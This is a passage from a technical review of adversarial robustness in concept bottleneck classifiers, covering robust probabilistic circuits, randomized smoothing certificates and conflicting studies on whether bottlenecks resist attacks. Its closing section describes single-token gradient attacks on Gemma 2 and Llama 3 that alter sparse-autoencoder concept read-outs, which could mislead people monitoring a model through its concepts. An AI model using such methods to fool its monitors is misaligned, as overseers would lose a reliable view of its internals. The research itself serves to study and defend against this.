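Chen and Zhao evaluated the method on four datasets that they built to have a large enough d_min. These are the accuracies on unaltered images:

| Data | d_min | r | Standard bottleneck model | Original circuit | Robust circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of three digits | 3 | 1 | 99.02% | 99.32% | 99.37% |
| Sum of five digits | 5 | 2 | 99.37% | 99.40% | 99.51% |
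| Synthetic faces | 4 | 1 | 99.83% | 99.95% | 99.95% |
| Traffic signs | 3 | 1 | 99.42% | 99.57% | 99.49% |

The neighbourhood rule lowers performance by at most 0.08 percentage points relative to the original circuit, but these tasks are unusually easy. The five-digit images use only 10 of the 100,000 possible digit combinations, so the model just has to tell 10 sequences apart.

Chen and Zhao had to change the traffic-sign task. The full dataset has a d_min of 1, because speed limits of 30 and 50 differ only in their text, so r is 0. Since r depends on the two closest classes, one such pair removes the protection for every other sign too. The reduced dataset merges 29 types of sign into four classes, one of which contains all eight speed limits, so the defended model cannot distinguish a limit of 30 from one of 120.

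In the main experiments, the attacker used PGD to make h misread one attribute at a time. On the five-digit images, with a limit of 0.11 on the change to each pixel value, accuracy fell below 40% for the original circuit but stayed above 80% for the robust one. With a Euclidean limit of 11, the original fell below 60% and the robust one again stayed above 80%. The two circuits did about equally well on the faces, and both beat the standard bottleneck model on the faces and the digits.

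The advantage was largest when at most r attributes were attacked. It reached 45 percentage points over the best alternative on three digits with one attacked, and 37 points on five digits with two attacked. It tended to shrink when more than r were attacked, as expected from the road-sign example.

The robust circuit did no better than the original on the traffic signs, and both lost their lead over the other models as the limit on pixel changes grew. Chen and Zhao found that attacking one attribute also made h mispredict the others. Every diamond in their data is white, so h may predict the colour from the diamond shape. One perturbation can then produce two wrong attributes when r allows only one.

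These attacks were weaker than they could have been because they maximised the error of h on attributes chosen in advance. An attacker who wants a wrong label would differentiate through the whole model and move probability from one neighbourhood to another. Maximising the error on a single attribute is a poor way to attack the robust circuit, because the circuit tolerates that kind of error.

The combination rule also favours classes with many listed combinations, since it adds up the circuit's predictions for all of them. The warning signs in the reduced dataset come from 12 original types and the priority-road sign from one. If each type has one listed combination, warnings count 12 times as much. A priority-road photograph whose neighbourhood has probability 0.90 would be classified as a warning sign if a warning neighbourhood had probability 0.08, since 12 × 0.08 = 0.96, which is more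 than 0.90.

One of Chen and Zhao's tests shows this bias. They increased r to 5 on the five-digit data, so that each neighbourhood covered nearly everything, and accuracy fell to 29.9%. Three of the 10 permitted sequences add up to 26, more than for any other sum, so a model that always answered 26 would be right about 30% of the time. The tested model's accuracy under attack was also 29.9%, because its answer no longer depended on the image.

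### The theorem about concept recognition

Chen and Zhao state that the robustness of a neural probabilistic circuit depends only on the robustness of its attribute recogniser, h. They measure changes by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities and lies between 0 and 1. They prove that a pixel perturbation changes the class probabilities by no more than it changes the probabilities of the attribute combinations. If the attributes are independent, the change in the combination probabilities is at most the sum of the changes for each attribute.

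To prove the theorem, let ΔP(a) be the change in the probability of combination a. The probability of class y changes by Σ P(y | a) × ΔP(a), whose absolute value is at most Σ P(y | a) × |ΔP(a)|. Summing this bound over all classes gives Σ |ΔP(a)|, because the probabilities P(y | a) sum to 1 for each a. Halving both sides gives the theorem.

The result holds because P(y | a) is a fixed table. By the data-processing inequality, passing two sets of probabilities through the same table can shrink the difference between them but never enlarge it. With a linear g followed by softmax, however, large weights can turn a small change in the scores into a large change in the class probabilities.

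The theorem also guarantees that small changes do not alter the label. If the most probable class leads by m, a total variation change below m/2 in the attribute probabilities cannot change the label, because that class loses less than m/2 and any other class gains less than m/2. A circuit that gives one class probability 0.99 and another 0.01 keeps its label unless the attribute probabilities change by at least 0.49.

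The step after the concept layer affects robustness, within the limit that h sets. The theorem gives only an upper limit, so "depends only on" is too strong. A table with the same class probabilities for every combination would never change its output, however badly h failed. The two circuits in the experiments share the same h and the same learned probabilities, yet one did more than twice as well as the other on the five-digit images under the same attack.

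The corresponding bound for the robust circuit can be much looser because it uses the largest relative change in any neighbourhood's probability. In the road-sign example, the attack on the colour raises the priority-road neighbourhood's probability from 0.00725 to 0.0956. The bound is therefore 0.0956/0.00725 − 1, or about 12, although the change in class probabilities cannot exceed 1 and is actually 0.088.

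Chen and Zhao also compare the two models in a theorem that assumes h satisfies differential privacy, which limits how much any output probability can change between nearby images. With a privacy parameter ε and K attributes, their limit for the robust circuit is e^(Kε) − 1. The limit for the original is larger by a factor of half the number of attribute combinations. At ε = 0.5, the value in their experiments, and with three attributes, the smaller limit is already about 3.5. Both limits exceed 1, so the theorem cannot show which model is more robust in that setting. The support for the neighbourhood rule comes from the experiments and the simple argument about r wrong attributes.

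### What remains for h to do

To defeat the robust circuit by making attributes wrong, an attacker must usually change at least r + 1 of them. The size of the pixel change this takes depends on h. If each attribute depends on separate pixels and flipping one takes a change of Euclidean size d, then flipping r + 1 of them takes a change of size d × √(r + 1). That is 1.4 times the change needed to flip one attribute when r = 1, and 1.7 times when r = 2.

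If the limit applies to each pixel value instead, flipping several attributes requires no higher limit than flipping one, because the attacker can change all the relevant pixels by the full amount at once. The results for attacks on a single digit therefore overstate the models' robustness, and Chen and Zhao found that every model became less accurate when they attacked more digits within the same limit.

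Where attributes share pixels, as colour and shape seem to in the traffic signs, one perturbation can change several of them even when its Euclidean norm is limited. To reduce this effect on a defence placed after the concept layer, Chen and Zhao adversarially trained h on images in which they had attacked a randomly chosen attribute. Attacks on one attribute then affected the others much less, and both circuits became more robust.

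They also suggest increasing r by repeating an attribute in the annotations. Three copies of the text attribute would put speed limits of 30 and 50 a distance of 3 apart. But if all three copies come from the same output of h, an attacker who changes that output changes all three, so the larger r gives no protection. Attributes that describe different features of the sign would be more useful, but would require new annotations.

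Neither defence protects the explanation. Under the strongest attacks on the digits and faces, h recognised the attacked attribute almost 0% of the time, even where the robust circuit still gave the right label. A person reading the attributes would read that the no-entry sign was white. SPECTRA does not stop a perturbation from erasing "curved beak" from the attributes of a correctly labelled bird.

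Certifying the label against every small pixel change would require bounds on both h and the rule that follows it. Manginas, Manginas and colleagues (2025) study this problem in *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Verification*, for systems in which a neural network feeds a probabilistic reasoner. They prove that exact verification is NP^#P-hard, meaning at least as hard as problems that combine a search with counting the solutions to another problem. Their method instead computes approximate bounds through the network and the reasoner.

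## Whether a concept bottleneck makes a classifier more robust

Researchers disagree about whether a concept bottleneck alone, without adversarial training, SPECTRA or the robust circuit, makes a classifier harder to fool than an ordinary network.

Rasheed, Abdelhamid and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Impact of Conceptual Bottlenecks on Adversarial Robustness*, conclude that a concept bottleneck makes a classifier more robust. They trained the same layers as a sequential bottleneck, as a joint bottleneck, and as an ordinary network with no concept labels. They used CUB with 112 concepts and the digits of ConceptMNIST, and attacked the labels with PGD, limiting how much each pixel value could change.

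On the digits, the sequential model did best once the limit on pixel changes passed 0.1, beating the joint model by 2.15 percentage points and the ordinary network by 3.67. On CUB, the ordinary network was more accurate on unaltered photographs and at limits from 0.0005 to 0.001. At 0.005, the sequential model led the joint model by 9.03 points and the ordinary network by 10.7. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, saving the image would round away a change of 0.001 but not one of 0.005, so the sequential model's lead matters more in practice.

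The joint model was less than 2 points better than the ordinary network in both comparisons. Rasheed and colleagues suggest that joint training lets fragile features reach the label.

The advantage disappeared after adversarial training. On CUB, the ordinary network then beat the bottleneck models by about 9 points and coped better with perturbation limits it had not trained on. It also did better against DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for a small perturbation that causes a mistake. On the digits, the results were mixed. Rasheed and colleagues describe DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner attacks only on the adversarially trained models, so their evidence that bottlenecks help without adversarial training comes only from PGD. Gradient masking could account for some of the sequential model's lead.

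*Are Inherently Interpretable Models More Robust?* (2025) also found that a concept bottleneck that recognises emotions in music was more robust than a black-box model. It was about as robust as adversarially trained models, but did not require computing adversarial examples. The experiment covered one model and one task.

### The filtering argument

Rasheed and colleagues explain their result by proposing that the concept layer keeps what matters for the label and discards the rest, which leaves an attacker less to exploit. They define a model's vulnerability as the length of the gradient of its output with respect to its input. By the chain rule, a bottleneck's gradient is the product of the gradients of h and g, and they expect this product to be smaller than an ordinary network's gradient.

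The chain rule gives no reason to expect a concept bottleneck to make a classifier more robust, because an ordinary network with the same layers factors in the same way. Discarding some of the input also does not limit how strongly h responds to the rest. For example, h(x) = 100x₁ ignores every pixel value but one, yet its Lipschitz constant is L = 100.

They also measure the filtered information as H(Y|X,C) − H(Y|X), the change in uncertainty about the label Y from learning the concepts C when the image X is already known. But the model computes C from X, so C adds no information and the difference is always zero. They also correctly state that C holds no more information about the label than X does, but this is equally true of the layers of an ordinary network and implies nothing about sensitivity.

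Sinha and Zhang, however, argue that attacks on concepts are even more dangerous than attacks on labels, because the concept space is sparser than the input space. Their argument is supported by Sinha and colleagues' erasure attacks, which changed the concepts but not the label. Rasheed and colleagues measured only labels, so both sets of results can be right.

### A test on generated images

Zhang and colleagues tried to separate these questions with an image generator. A generator turns a list of random numbers, the latent code, into a picture. They took generators that already produced birds or everyday objects and froze them. Inside each one, an added pair of networks translates the generator's internal features into concept scores and back. This allows two kinds of change:

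- adding noise of a chosen length to the latent code, which alters the whole picture gradually
- swapping the "present" and "absent" scores of randomly chosen concepts before the generator draws the picture.

Two classifiers then label the picture. One is an ordinary ResNet-50, and the other is a post-hoc concept bottleneck on the same frozen ResNet-50.

Zhang and colleagues used 15 concepts for CUB. Their second dataset was RIVAL-10, which has about 26,000 photographs of ten everyday classes with 18 annotated attributes. They kept only generated pictures on which both classifiers agreed and treated the shared answer as correct. They then drew five random subsets of 200 pictures and counted how often each change altered the label. These are the averages for CUB:

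| Change | Ordinary ResNet-50 | Bottleneck |
|---|---|---|
| Latent noise of length 0.05 | 27.1% | 31.4% |
| Latent noise of length 0.1 | 42.2% | 46.6% |
| Latent noise of length 0.3 | 74.6% | 76.6% |
| Latent noise of length 0.5 | 86.3% | 87.8% |
| Latent noise of length 0.8 | 92.6% | 93.2% |
| 1 concept flipped | 42.7% | 45.0% |
| 2 concepts flipped | 58.4% | 60.9% |
| 5 concepts flipped | 77.7% | 80.1% |
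| 10 concepts flipped | 90.0% | 90.4% |

The bottleneck's label changed more often in all nine rows, but by at most 4.4 percentage points. Because one of nine comparisons can easily look significant by chance, Zhang and colleagues applied the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which requires stronger evidence when there are more comparisons. Only the difference at five flipped concepts remained significant, with a corrected p-value of 0.032; the others had corrected values between 0.07 and 0.10. The consistent direction suggests a small real difference between these two classifiers, but the test does not measure how much the gap would vary if someone trained them again.

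Flipping a single concept changed the ordinary network's label 43% of the time, even though that network has no concept layer, because the flip also changed the picture. A bird with a different wing colour may belong to another species, so some of these label changes are correct. How often the label changes is therefore a poor measure of adversarial robustness.

On RIVAL-10, the latent noise almost never changed either classifier's label. Even flipping ten concepts changed the label only about 6% of the time for both.

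Zhang and colleagues also tested PixPNet, an interpretable classifier that compares parts of an image with learned prototypes. In all four settings they reported, its label on generated birds changed more often than the ordinary network's, by 3 to 5 points.

### Randomized smoothing

Random changes show how a classifier typically behaves, but a certificate has to cover the worst change. Zhang and colleagues computed certificates by randomized smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, put on a tight footing. The method takes the most common label among many noisy copies, as Zeng and colleagues did, but adds the Gaussian noise, with standard deviation σ, to the image itself. If that label has probability p_A and the runner-up p_B, the smoothed label cannot change within the Euclidean radius

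R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard Gaussian variable falls below with probability p. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.8 and p_B = 0.1, the radius is 0.25 × (0.84 + 1.28) = 0.53.

The proof considers the classifier that would be easiest to attack given these probabilities. With two classes, A and B, that classifier has a flat boundary, with all of B on the side the attacker moves towards. If 90% of the noisy copies get label A, the boundary lies 1.28σ away, because a Gaussian variable exceeds 1.28 standard deviations 10% of the time. Moving the image by 1.28σ puts it on the boundary, where the vote is tied. Every other classifier with the same vote needs at least as large a move. Since the easiest classifier to attack changes its label just beyond R, no larger radius can be guaranteed from the vote alone.

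The proof assumes nothing about the classifier, so it also holds for a bottleneck with a side channel. The true probabilities are unknown, so Cohen and colleagues estimate them from 100,000 noisy copies of the input and use a cautious lower bound on p_A. Their method abstains if that bound is not above one half, and its certificates are wrong with probability at most 0.1%. An attacker working just inside the radius can still cause many abstentions.

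On ImageNet, a smoothed ResNet-50 had an ordinary accuracy of 57% and certified 37% of images at radius 1, compared with 22.4% for the much larger LipNeXt network. Smoothing took 110 seconds per image on 2019 hardware. The network also has to be trained on noisy images, because ordinary training data contains nothing like them.

Smoothing only the label leaves the concept scores that explain it unprotected. If a designer smooths the concept scores instead, each score changes at a rate of at most 0.4/σ, so the combined rate L for 112 concepts is at most 0.4 × √112 / σ, or 4.2/σ. With σ = 0.5 and a concept radius ρ of 0.46, the label is guaranteed not to change within a radius ρ/L of about 0.05. Smoothing the label directly guarantees a radius of 0.64 if 90% of the noisy copies agree. A designer who needs guarantees for both the label and the concepts could compute them separately, but they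 would apply to different smoothed models unless the label is also computed from the smoothed concepts.

### Certificates for generated birds

Zhang and colleagues added the noise to the latent code instead of the pixels. On CUB, the ordinary network generally had the better certificates. Smoothed accuracy here is the share of pictures whose smoothed label matches the reference, with abstentions counted as errors:

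| σ | Smoothed accuracy, ResNet-50 | Smoothed accuracy, bottleneck | Radius, ResNet-50 | Radius, bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 96.2% | 97.4% | 0.023 | 0.022 |
| 0.05 | 88.4% | 84.9% | 0.075 | 0.067 |
| 0.10 | 81.7% | 77.2% | 0.103 | 0.092 |
| 0.30 | 62.4% | 57.1% | 0.126 | 0.118 |

On RIVAL-10, both classifiers had a certified radius of 0.246 at σ = 0.10. This tie is not very informative because each certificate used only 1,000 noisy copies, and both classifiers had reached the largest radius that number allows. Even if all 1,000 copies agree, the lower bound on p_A is about 0.993 or 0.994, which limits the radius to about 2.5σ.

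On CUB, the certificates against flipped concepts covered fewer than 0.01 flips on average for both classifiers, too few for differences between the classifiers to be meaningful. When the smoothing flips each concept with probability 0.1, a label needs more than 94% of the votes to be guaranteed against one further flip. Few labels reach that share because at least one of the 15 concepts flips in 79% of the copies, and a single flip often changes the label.

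### Optimised attacks

The ranking changed when Zhang and colleagues replaced random changes with a gradient attack through the generator and the classifier together. They used APGD-CE, an automatically tuned version of PGD that is one of the four attacks in AutoAttack. The table shows the percentage of labels that survived on generated birds:

| Attacked layer of the generator | Size limit | ResNet-50 | Bottleneck | Smoothed ResNet-50 | Smoothed bottleneck |
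|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent code | 0.01 | 29.5% | 37.5% | 33.5% | 47% |
| Latent code | 0.03 | 8% | 23.5% | 16.5% | 33.5% |
| Concept scores | 0.01 | 72% | 60.5% | 80.5% | 71% |
| Concept scores | 0.03 | 44% | 41% | 58.5% | 55.5% |

The bottleneck was more robust to changes in the latent code but less robust to changes in the concept scores. The figures are in steps of half a percentage point, which suggests that each comes from 200 pictures. If so, the 3-point gap in the last row could be due to chance, but the gaps of 8 to 15 points are less likely to be.

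Oddly, the bottleneck did worse under random latent noise but better under an attack on the same latent code. It may have fewer directions in which a small change is very harmful, even though its label is a little less stable in an average direction. Or its gradients may guide the attack less well. Running all four attacks of AutoAttack would help tell these explanations apart. Smoothing raised the survival rate in every row, although the concept version lowered accuracy on unattacked pictures to 88.5% for the ResNet-50 and 82.5% for the bottleneck.

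### Similar classes and different concept lists

Zhang and colleagues then made RIVAL-10 harder by adding five or ten classes, either similar to or unlike the original ten. With five similar classes, latent noise of length 0.5 changed the ordinary network's label 11.7% of the time and the bottleneck's 8.3%. With ten similar classes, the figures were 9.9% and 7.4%. They conclude that bottlenecks particularly suit tasks with similar classes, provided the designer chooses the concepts carefully.

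Their own results with a different backbone weaken this conclusion. When they repeated the test with ten similar classes on DenseNet-161, the same noise changed the ordinary network's label 9.1% of the time and the bottleneck's 12.2% of the time. The bottleneck was also less stable under random changes on CUB, whose birds are very similar to each other.

The concept list also affected which network was more robust. With ten dissimilar classes and the DenseNet, flipping ten of 18 concepts changed the ordinary network's label 35.5% of the time and the bottleneck's 38.4%. With 27 concepts, the rates were 14.2% and 10.3%, so the bottleneck became the more robust of the two. But the ordinary network's rate fell by more than half even though it doesn't use concepts. The longer list had changed the generator, and therefore the test, as well as the bottleneck.

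Rasheed and colleagues found similarly uneven results when they gave their digit models extra concepts such as closed loops and line intersections. Under attack, the joint model matched the ordinary network with up to three extra concepts and overtook the sequential model at four. Its performance then rose and fell as they added more.

### How much the generator experiments settle

The tests on generated pictures allow a controlled comparison, but they do not include the attack over which the disagreement began, which changes the pixels of a real photograph within a size limit. A distance of 0.03 in a latent code also does not correspond to a fixed amount of change in the pixels.

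Testing only on pictures where both classifiers agree gives them a common starting point, but it excludes the pictures where the bottleneck's loss of information changed the answer. This may make the bottleneck look better than it is. Both classifiers can also agree on a wrong label.

The frozen backbone matters most for the disagreement. Rasheed and colleagues trained the whole network to predict concepts, so training could make h ignore some pixels that an ordinary network would respond to. Zhang and colleagues' bottleneck takes its input from an already trained ResNet-50, so both of their classifiers process the pixels identically up to the embedding. Their experiment therefore tests whether the projection and the linear g help, not whether training on concepts makes the earlier layers less sensitive.

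### What h discards and what g amplifies

The mixed results make more sense if we consider the two stages separately. Suppose two numbers describe an image, the curvature of the beak and the texture of the back, and the concept list covers only curvature.

In one example, two bird species differ by 1 in curvature and texture carries no information about the species, but an ordinary network has learned to give texture twice the weight of curvature. A typical bird is 0.5 from the network's decision boundary along the curvature axis, but because the boundary is tilted, its nearest point is only 0.5 / √5 = 0.22 away. A bottleneck that discards texture increases this distance to 0.5, which more than doubles the robustness.

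In the other case, the species differ by 0.2 in curvature and by 1 in texture. An ordinary network can use both, so its boundary can be up to 0.51 from each species (half of √(0.04 + 1)). The bottleneck can use only curvature, so its radius is at most 0.1. To match the lead that texture alone would give, g must weight curvature five times as heavily as it would weight texture, which amplifies any change an attacker makes to curvature.

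A bottleneck thus helps when h discards variation that would have misled the classifier, and hurts when h discards evidence, leaving g to rely on small differences in what remains. Fifteen concepts are few for telling CUB's species apart, while 18 attributes are plenty for ten everyday classes, which is consistent with the small deficit on CUB and the near-tie on RIVAL-10. The choice of g also matters, since Chen and Zhao's two circuits shared the same h but differed widely under attack.

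The example may also explain why adversarial training reversed the ranking in Rasheed and colleagues' CUB results. An ordinary network can learn from attacked images to ignore texture where it misleads and keep using it where it helps, but a bottleneck without a texture concept cannot. This explanation is an inference from a toy model, and measuring the Jacobian of each trained network would test it directly.

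### Concept read-outs in language models

Similar fragility appears in language models. A sparse autoencoder is a network that expresses a language model's internal activations as a combination of a few entries, called latents, from a very large dictionary. Researchers then label each latent with a human-readable concept. In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) studied how much these concepts change when an attacker replaces or adds a single token (a word or part of a word).

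The attack used gradients to search for the most harmful token and was tested on Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models. In the main test, on a version of Gemma 2 with a dictionary of 131,000 latents, one token left only about 20% to 30% of the most active latents unchanged. When the attack targeted the concepts of an unrelated text, one token could nearly double the overlap with that text. The attack could also switch more than 60% of individually chosen latents, and about 90% when the aim was to turn them off. It failed to switch on the latents with the lowest activation, probably because many of these never activate for any input.

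Replacing one word with a synonym, without any attack, reduced the overlap with the original set of active latents by about 30%, but it never switched the individual latents that Li and colleagues had selected.

They attribute the fragility to the autoencoder rather than the language model. To check this, they trained simple linear classifiers on the model's activations to detect one broad concept per dataset, such as whether a prompt is harmful. After the attack, these classifiers missed the concept at most 4.5 percentage points more often. This shows that the broad concept remained in the activations, but they may have changed in finer ways that the classifiers did not measure.

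The autoencoder corresponds to the last step of h in a post-hoc bottleneck, because it turns an existing embedding into named concepts. It keeps only the strongest latents, so a small change in the activations can replace one latent with another. In Li and colleagues' setting, however, the language model's answer is not computed from the concepts. An attack can therefore mislead someone who monitors the model through its concepts while the answer stays much the same. Erasure attacks similarly remove concepts from a bird image that the classifier still labels correctly.
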